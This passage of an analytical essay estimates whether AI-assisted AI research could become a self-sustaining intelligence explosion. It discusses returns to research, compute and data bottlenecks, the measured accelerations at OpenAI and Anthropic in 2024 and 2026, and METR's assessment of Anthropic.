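is greater than 1. This ratio is the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of effort produces more than enough extra efficiency to pay for the next.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1 − *g*) times as long as the one before.

| λ | β | *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (first doubling = 1) |
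|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 |

In the first case, infinitely many doublings would take only 3.4 times as long as the first one. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so the equation must stop holding before then. Ho and Whitfill (2025) add in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even infinitely many brilliant researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish. In the last case, AI systems still improve AI, but progress slows.

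Near the threshold, the difference builds up slowly, as it does in a reactor. With λ at 1, ten doublings take about 8 times as long as the first one alone if *r* is 1.07, and about 13 times as long if *r* is 0.93. An observer might need several rounds to tell which side of the threshold the loop was on.

The equation also shows how progress can be smooth relative to inputs but jump in calendar time, as Google DeepMind's researchers think possible. If *r* is 2, each doubling of cumulative research effort makes software four times as efficient, whether the doubling takes people two years or AI systems two weeks. Progress would also jump relative to the number of chips, because that number would not have changed.

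### When people still do part of the research

AI systems needn't do all the research for the loop to accelerate. Suppose a 1 percent rise in software efficiency raises total research effort by *s* percent. In the case above, *s* was 1. If AI systems do only part of the work, *s* is normally smaller, and the loop accelerates when

*s* · *r* > 1

Progress accelerates once *s* passes 0.5 if *r* is 2, or 0.93 if *r* is 1.07. If *r* is below 1, *s* would have to exceed 1, which is possible only if better software makes AI researchers more skilled as well as more numerous. A gradual improvement in research ability could therefore cross a threshold.

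Progress also speeds up below the threshold. If people and chips keep adding to research effort at a steady rate, the loop eventually makes software progress

1 / (1 − *s* · *r*)

times as fast as it would otherwise be. An *s* · *r* of 0.5 doubles the pace, and 0.9 makes it ten times as fast. A developer could therefore see very large gains from AI research without an explosion.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how close the loop is to the threshold. They took *r* to be about 1 and calculated that making software 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. On these figures, the loop sustains itself if each additional point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimated a gain of about 9 percent per point, based on Anthropic employees' own reports of how much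 AI speeds up their work. They think the reports are probably too optimistic, but that the gain per point is rising.

Even if the loop crosses the threshold, the acceleration may be only what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient cuts the total compute from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes about twice as efficient. Further work on that process would save almost no compute. Some improvements also have low ceilings. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

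AI researchers also seem to run out of ideas sooner than people do. Cunningham and colleagues report tests in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model that people had already optimized heavily. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but mostly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors could still speed up training for about $2,500 per 1 percent gain. If this is typical, *s* could fall as developers run more copies of the same AI researcher.

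### Estimates of the returns to research

If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Erdil and colleagues also used more careful statistical methods. For chess, they measured how much less computing Stockfish, a free chess program, needed over time to play equally well. They found an *r* of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which puts the chance of a true value above 1 at roughly one in eight. Their estimates for other kinds of software were above 1 but very uncertain.

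Most later estimates are slightly above the threshold. Davidson and Houlden (2025) used 1.2 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Tadepalli (2026) got 1.07 in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and compared it with the earlier figures.

| Source | Kind of software | Estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
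| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

These numbers depend heavily on what counts as research effort. For the 1.89, Ho and Whitfill counted published papers on language processing. But language models also use ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature that came largely from work on images. When Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's staff and computing power instead, their growth rates gave an *r* of about 0.96. Tadepalli counted only staff. Dividing Tadepalli's efficiency figure by Ho and Whitfill's broader measure of effort would lower the result from 1.07 to about 0.8.

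The pace of software progress is just as uncertain. The figure of 0.96 is based on efficiency tripling every year. Epoch AI points out that this may be too conservative, since Ho's later best guess was tenfold a year. With the same growth in research effort, tenfold progress gives an *r* of 2.0, and Ho's range of 2- to 50-fold gives 0.6 to 3.4.

The equation itself may also be wrong. Erdil and colleagues warn that often no available measure of research effort improves its fit to the data. In those cases, an equation in which effort makes no difference fits about as well, so the original equation is a poor basis for predicting what a millionfold increase in effort would do.

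Tadepalli mainly objects that the equation treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that can't easily replace one another, and AI has to improve in both efficiency, which lets the same chips do more work on tasks AI can already do, and capability, which lets AI do tasks that only people could do before. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers must cover more and more tasks.

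Improvements in capability and efficiency both need returns above 1. Tadepalli estimated capability from METR's time horizon and the lengths of the tasks METR uses. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people. The returns were 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

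When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli says this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only represent the spread of published evidence. The share was zero in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. A good measurement of how quickly frontier models are becoming more efficient would probably do more to settle the question than another model of the loop.

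### Algorithms that work better at large scale

Nearly all estimates of *r* from language models may be too high. Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs. As developers increase their training budgets, the savings from these algorithms grow, and the gain counts as software progress. In a software intelligence explosion, training budgets would hardly grow, so little of this gain would occur.

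Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) suggested that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve *r* and could well prevent an explosion. In November, Davidson argued that the correction is probably much smaller and depends on how AI companies measure their progress.

Davidson uses invented numbers to show how software progress can be overstated. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another, using better algorithms, with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10²⁶ operations, so the new algorithms seem to be 3.3 times as efficient. For a fair comparison, the company should also train a model with the 2026 algorithms on the 2025 compute budget. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the new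 ones are only 2.5 times as efficient at constant compute. On a logarithmic scale, the first method overstates software progress, and therefore *r*, by 31 percent.

But Davidson guesses that companies make such comparisons every few months. Compute that triples in a year grows only about 1.3-fold in three months, so it inflates the gain from each new algorithm less. Spreading the same yearly improvement over four comparisons would reduce the overstatement to about 8 percent.

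This is reassuring about companies' internal figures but less so about published ones, because many of those compare algorithms over several years of rapid growth in compute. Even a small correction matters near the threshold. Correcting Tadepalli's 1.07 for an 8 percent overstatement lowers it to 0.99, which is below the threshold. Davidson asks companies to publish the results of both calculations, which would make most of this guesswork unnecessary.

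Researchers may also have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their budgets kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories do now. That might not be enough. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the largest algorithmic advances so far needed a lot of compute to develop and test, and researchers couldn't simply scale them up from small versions.

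### Experiments need chips

An AI company could have a million AIs doing research and still not have enough chips to test their ideas. Whether this shortage would stop the loop depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company uses σ percent more compute per worker.

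In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what each possibility implies when the number of AI researchers grows but the number of chips does not.

| σ | Effect on research | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | More thinking can make up for a lack of experiments | *r* > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Extra researchers help, but less and less | *r* · (1 − compute's share of research) > 1 |
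| Below 1 | Research effort reaches a ceiling | β < 0, so ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

They estimated σ from the staff, wages and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two opposite answers. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, which means that researchers and compute replace each other easily. But the largest models were also growing, so if researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current model, each experiment was becoming more expensive even as chips got cheaper. Allowing for this gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.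 A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

The data can't show which of these answers is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, because σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they calculated the price of compute another way.

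Even in the middle case, where σ is 1, compute seriously limits the loop. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of spending on AI research, so a thousandfold increase in researchers raises research effort only tenfold, and *r* has to exceed 3 for an explosion. Dividing *r* by 3 brings the threshold back to 1. Their estimate for language models then falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and even the *r* of 2.0 for tenfold yearly software progress falls to 0.67. Tadepalli's model doesn't include this bottleneck, so if experiments are hard to replace, an explosion is less likely than its results suggest.

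AI researchers might get around the shortage by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. If they could predict the result of a large training run from one a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. But one such improvement doesn't change the conditions in the table. To keep the loop going, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Algorithms that behave differently at large scale make this harder.

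The strongest objection to an intelligence explosion on a fixed supply of chips seems to be that a lack of compute would hold research back, though the evidence for it is weak. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress. AI companies could run the same experiment with teams of AIs.

### Data may run short

A shortage of training data could weaken the loop in other ways. Forethought thinks the quantity of data matters least, because more efficient software needs less compute and less data to reach the same ability, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments.

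Data quality is more of a concern. Developers have improved their data partly by filtering out bad text and paying experts for good examples. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to make the data itself. It could do this by thinking for much longer about each example, or by setting problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.

Another difficulty is that AI systems may be worse at research on new techniques than on old ones. Today's models learned a great deal about Transformers from the many papers, tutorials and programs people have written. If an AI system invents a replacement, its successors will at first have almost nothing about it to learn from. AI systems could write the missing material, but that takes time and computing power.

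Forethought expects these problems to slow the loop without stopping it from accelerating. If every step takes 50 percent longer, each can still be shorter than the one before. In the growth equation, this lowers *k* but leaves *r* unchanged. With an *r* of 2, each doubling still takes 0.71 times as long as the last. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the whole process take more than twice as long.

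This is right if the handicap stays constant. If good data becomes harder to produce as AI moves further beyond human experts, the effect is more like a larger β, which does lower *r*. Past estimates of *r* may also include many gains from data that people could supply only once. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. Forethought notes that data in some fields is already close to the level of the best experts. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the problem is probably small.

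Data could matter more before the loop starts. Developers have plenty of code to train models on but few records of how good researchers decide what to try next. If skills learned in one part of research don't transfer well to others, automating the whole job could require new training tasks for nearly every part.

### The limits of choosing better ideas

Intelligence might also speed up research less than people expect. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) describes research as a search through many ideas, most of which don't work. Intelligence helps a researcher choose what to test, but it doesn't make the tests faster.

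In Luuk's model, a researcher recognizes a productive idea with probability *i* and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction *p* of the ideas are productive, the chance of choosing one of them is

*i* + (1 − *i*) · *p*

Intelligence helps most where good ideas are rare, but even there the gain has a limit. If half of all ideas are productive, a perfect researcher, with an *i* of 1, finds them only 1.8 times as fast as a researcher with an *i* of 0.1. If one in a hundred is productive, the perfect researcher is 9.2 times as fast. The advantage can never be more than 10 times, the ratio of the two values of *i*.

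The time each test takes also sets a minimum on how long research takes. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect researcher needed 9.4 units of time to finish in a digital field and 902 in a physical one, where each test took 100 times as long.

The argument is stronger for fields such as drug development than for AI research. The limit of 10 comes from giving the weaker researcher an *i* of 0.1. With 0.001, the limit would be 1,000, and nobody knows where human AI researchers are on this scale. In the model, each researcher also tests one idea at a time, while AI researchers could run many tests at once if they had enough chips. Better software can also reduce the compute each test needs, a feedback that Luuk's fixed test time leaves out. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital fields.

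But some digital tests are slow too. The largest training runs take months. If researchers can't learn what they need from smaller runs, they would have to wait for the results even if they always chose the best ideas to test.

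## What caused the accelerations measured in 2024 and 2026

Since 2024, researchers have measured several accelerations in AI progress. They differ in timing, size and whose models produced them, so they may have different causes.

| Measure | Sped up from | New pace relative to the old |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best model from any company | April 2024 | 1.9 times |
| METR's time horizon, counted in doublings | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
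| Anthropic's version of the index, Anthropic models only | October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 times |

AI systems' help with AI research can't explain the 2024 acceleration, because coding agents were still too weak to help much that year. Many people nevertheless think such help caused both the 2024 and 2026 accelerations.

### Reasoning models and the 2024 break

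Epoch AI found the first break by fitting two connected straight lines to the best ECI scores over time. The pace rose by about 90 percent, from roughly 8 points a year to 15. The same method showed a smaller acceleration, about 40 percent, in METR's time horizons. *METR Time Horizons* later reported a larger change, with the doubling time falling from seven months to about three and a half in more recent models. The change is larger partly because METR compared recent models with a trend going back to 2019.

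Reasoning models could have caused the break dated to April 2024, even though OpenAI didn't introduce o1 until that September. The date comes from fitting two connected lines, which can't represent a jump. Suppose scores rose by 8 points a year, jumped by 3 points in September 2024, and then rose by 15 points a year. If we extend the later line backward, it meets the earlier one in April, about five months before the jump.

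In a second analysis, published in April 2026, Epoch AI allowed for a jump. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series and checked how well they predicted the following months. On three of four measures, separate lines for models with and without reasoning gave the best predictions. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Some smoothly accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so the break may not have been sharp.

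In a comment added in late 2026 to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a series of short posts, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the field's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no break that year. If OpenAI had crossed a threshold in scale, a rival with similar models should have crossed it at about the same time. Anthropic had such a model in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released in June 2024 and scored 130 on the index, slightly more than GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3 also had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, so it hadn't crossed a threshold in pretraining either. The main difference was OpenAI's new training method, which suggests that an enabling technique caused the acceleration.

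A new technique can explain the jump in 2024, but progress could stay faster afterward only if something else kept growing. When OpenAI introduced o1, it reported that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning and for answering. Developers had previously used little compute for either, so both uses could grow very quickly. The most likely explanation is therefore that an enabling technique caused the jump, and a growing supply of compute and training tasks made the later trend steeper.

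The fourth measure in Epoch AI's analysis gives some support to the second half of this account. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine learning problem, without outside tools. Scores on this benchmark rose in a straight line. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of work. If reasoning had improved everything equally, scores should have accelerated here too. However, there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

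### A one-time gain or a measurement error?

The faster pace after 2024 could also be temporary. If reinforcement learning grows from 1 percent to 50 percent of a developer's training compute, it gets 50 times as much compute even if the total stays the same. At fivefold growth a year, that increase would normally take 2.4 years. Its share can then at most double again. After that, its compute can grow only as fast as the total, and progress should slow.

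There is no clear sign of this slowdown yet. On Anthropic's version of the index, OpenAI's models rose from 149 points with o3 in April 2025 to 176.4 with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, or about 17 points a year. But OpenAI's pretraining also improved a great deal in 2026, which could have hidden a slowdown in the gains from reinforcement learning.

The accelerations could also be measurement errors. Both measures that accelerated in 2024 depend heavily on programming and other tasks that a computer can grade. If developers began to train specifically for such tasks, both would accelerate even if general ability didn't, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Ho and colleagues also found, using simulated data, that methods for detecting breaks in a trend can give false alarms.

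Errors from uncertainty about how long people need for each task seem too small to matter much to the doubling time. METR treats these times as exactly known, although some estimates rest on a few attempts and some on none. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested.

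### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The 2026 acceleration at OpenAI looks very different. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses that OpenAI had published. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. At the new pace, loss falls as much in nine months as it would in more than five years at the old one.

The sevenfold figure is approximate. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish article on METR's analysis, gives a range of roughly four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on both companies' data, puts that model's loss at 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so including it would not remove the break.

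More reinforcement learning can't explain this break, because OpenAI measured the models as they were before that stage. Either pretraining itself or the work that went into it must have improved.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't require research to have sped up at all. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied the ordinary human research that had accumulated in the meantime, and then trained larger models on chips it already had. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. There were five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough for a few overlapping runs. gw doesn't claim that this is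 definitely what happened, but thinks other explanations should have to do better than it.

Such an overhang could plausibly produce an improvement of this size. At the elevenfold yearly growth in effective compute estimated earlier, two years amount to a 121-fold increase. With the two scaling-law exponents from the discussion of compute, this would remove between 36 and 52 percent of the avoidable error. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.90 to 0.76. If the lowest achievable loss is 0.60, OpenAI removed 47 percent of the avoidable error, within that range. If it is 0.70, OpenAI removed 70 percent, and a two-year backlog wouldn't be enough. Both exponents also come from other kinds of text, so the calculation shows only that gw's explanation could work.

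The overhang also makes the ratio of seven misleading, because the old pace of 0.022 a year comes from a period when OpenAI's pretraining was partly stuck. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by an average of 0.041 a year, and the recent pace is a little less than four times that. If gw is right, loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

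AI systems might still have helped, by finding the fault in pretraining or by turning old research into working code much faster than people would have. Brockman described when the ideas arrived in a model, but not who combined them.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own losses on December 4, 2026, so readers can check whether the break was unique to OpenAI. 机器之心 lists the values.

| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss |
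|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic and OpenAI tested their models on different text, so we can compare how much each curve's slope changed but not the loss values themselves. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then roughly twice as fast, by 0.043 a year, from Mythos Preview to the November model.

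Even this figure may be too high. The early dates are mostly release dates, while the last two are dates when the models existed inside the company. This switch shortens the time between the later points on the curve and makes it steeper there. According to Techkoll, METR also thinks Anthropic's loss has fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR suggests this is partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was flat.

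This comparison suggests a mixture of causes. If AI assistance sped up pretraining research by about the same amount everywhere, it could account for a doubling at both companies. The rest of OpenAI's acceleration would then need another cause, and a backlog is the obvious candidate. This is still mostly a guess, because there are only two companies to compare and one of them may have only doubled its pace.

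### Possible errors in the loss data

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it had little text that its models hadn't been trained on.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o in 2024, which may have distorted the measured loss. Suppose predicting a text takes 1,000 bits in total. With 1,000 tokens, the loss is 1 bit per token. A tokenizer that splits the same text into 900 longer tokens raises the loss to 1.11 bits per token, although the model predicts the text equally well. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the change could have hidden real progress in 2024 and made the loss look too flat in the years before the break. It couldn't have caused the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

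Ord also objects that OpenAI tested the models on code. If newer models see more code in training, they will predict code better without necessarily improving at anything else. Ivanov measured the losses of open models on web pages, code and a mixture of other text, using only material written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three kinds of text rose and fell together, and the choice of text made little difference to the relationship between loss and ability.

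This makes Ord's objection less likely to be a serious problem, but Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's models. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the same 13 models' per-character losses on several kinds of recent text.

### Why the capabilities index shows no matching break

Neither ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI), METR's combined score, shows a break in its trend in early 2026. If OpenAI's models had become much better at predicting text, we might expect their test scores to have started improving faster.

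Techkoll describes a possible explanation that three METR researchers proposed in an informal note on December 5. A model's test score depends on the quality of its base model and on how well it uses additional output tokens, such as those it writes while reasoning. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so progress in either factor can raise the score. The factor that was improving in OpenAI's models has changed over time. The note had less review than METR's usual reports and doesn't necessarily give METR's overall view.

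Values from 机器之心 show how the balance shifted. The scores are from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| OpenAI model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points in 11 months while loss hardly changed. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by about 27 points in 19 months and loss fell by 0.141. OpenAI's gains seem to have come mostly from reasoning in the first period, with pretraining contributing much more in the second than it had in the first. Two successive sources of progress could therefore have produced a fairly steady overall trend.

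This would mean that the index can keep rising in a straight line even when the driver of progress changes. But this explanation only works if the gains from reasoning slowed at about the time pretraining improved, and nobody has shown independently that they did. Three other explanations are possible. The fall in loss may overstate how much the base models improved. A given fall in loss may add less capability at this level than it did before. And *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) suggests that the index may tend to form straight lines because researchers design new benchmarks around what current models can and can't do.

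More open-ended tests might detect changes that the indexes miss. METR added some to its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in one of these tests, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Rapid progress on tasks with clear answers may therefore be a poor measure of progress in the judgment that research requires.

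### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence that AI assistance has sped up AI progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. Over 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

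METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, so the choice of method adds about as much uncertainty as the limited number of models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but that a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising.

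When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the same rate of progress before and after. The unreleased models make that explanation less plausible because their scores kept rising quickly after the jump.

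dprkay redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper line afterward. The later pace was then 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the steeper line ten weeks later gave 1.69. A new model needs time to affect research, since researchers have to learn to use it and then train its successor, so some delay is realistic. dprkay's guess is that progress ran about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

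### Compute and AI assistance at Anthropic

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's later disclosures fit this. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) says that most Claude models released in 2026 were each trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶.

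This makes one environmental explanation unlikely but leaves others open. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company could therefore progress faster by running many more experiments, even if its final training runs stayed on their old trend. Anthropic may also have gained from better training tasks or from hiring.

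METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. If progress rose to 1.9 times its old pace, AI assistance would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. This calculation assumes that the effects of the causes add up, but AI assistants are probably more useful to a team that also has more chips.

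METR called the 80 percent figure substantially uncertain and thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. dprkay notes that 2 of the 11 researchers quoted in the study mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic replaced with the words "redacted non-AI factor" in the published version.

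Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica points out that METR's team also couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

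The study therefore gives the public a measured acceleration and an expert judgment about its cause. The judgment deserves some weight because METR saw data that nobody else outside the company has seen. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low. But unlike the company, METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

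### How much AI would have to help

One way to judge the 80 percent estimate is to calculate how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress, as Ajeya Cotra does in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the study and didn't see the redacted evidence.

Effective compute grows through better software and more training compute. If each normally contributes half of the growth and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. If software normally contributes two thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

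Software research in turn needs both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't speed up, labor has to increase by the square of the desired speedup, so doubling or tripling the pace takes four to nine times as much labor. Ideas also get harder to find as research goes faster, so keeping up the new pace takes even more. Cotra estimates that it takes roughly ten times as much labor, equivalent to every researcher working ten times as fast.

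Anthropic's staff say that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's result. This agreement is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and the calculation could easily have given 5 or 20. But anyone who attributes the doubling mainly to AI has to believe that AI makes staff several times as productive, which would take far more than helping with a third of the coding.

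### Did Anthropic get the reasoning speed-up late?

nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. In each case the trend was roughly straight before and after the break. If reasoning had doubled the pace of the field and AI assistance had doubled it again, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. Anthropic may simply have reached large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI.

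Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 to coding agents, so we should be careful about crediting them with a similar acceleration at a rival. METR's view that other factors probably mattered in late 2025 is also consistent with this explanation.

Some evidence counts against reinforcement learning as the cause of the break in Anthropic's trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, scored 140.5 on AECI in February 2025, according to 机器之心. Its predecessor scored 132.9 with the same pretraining loss. Anthropic was therefore already gaining from reinforcement learning eight months before its trend broke, although it may have scaled up the method later.

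Anthropic's earlier pace also wasn't slow. dprkay gives the recent trend on METR's chart as 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15, the same as the field's pace after reasoning models arrived. OpenAI has gained about 17 points a year since o3. If Anthropic had only caught up with OpenAI's method, we would expect its pace to be near 17 too. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic tests its own models with the best internal settings and OpenAI's with the public ones. But that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

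The loss curve, which Kaplan notes doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, is harder to reconcile with nostalgebraist's explanation. If Anthropic had sped up only because it used more reinforcement learning, its loss should have kept falling at the old rate, but it seems to have fallen about twice as fast in 2026. A late gain from reasoning can explain only part of the acceleration, probably the early part.

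### Observations that would separate the explanations

The rival explanations make different predictions about data that the companies either have already or will have within a year or so.

| Explanation | What we should see |
|---|---|
| OpenAI worked through a backlog | Its loss falls more slowly once the backlog is gone, and most of the improvements turn out to date from 2024 and 2025 |
| Anthropic got the reasoning speed-up late | Its scores keep rising at the new pace without speeding up further, and its loss shows no lasting break |
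| AI assistance sped up research | Loss and scores speed up further at both companies as their AI systems improve |
| The loss measurements are misleading | OpenAI's break shrinks or disappears on other kinds of text |

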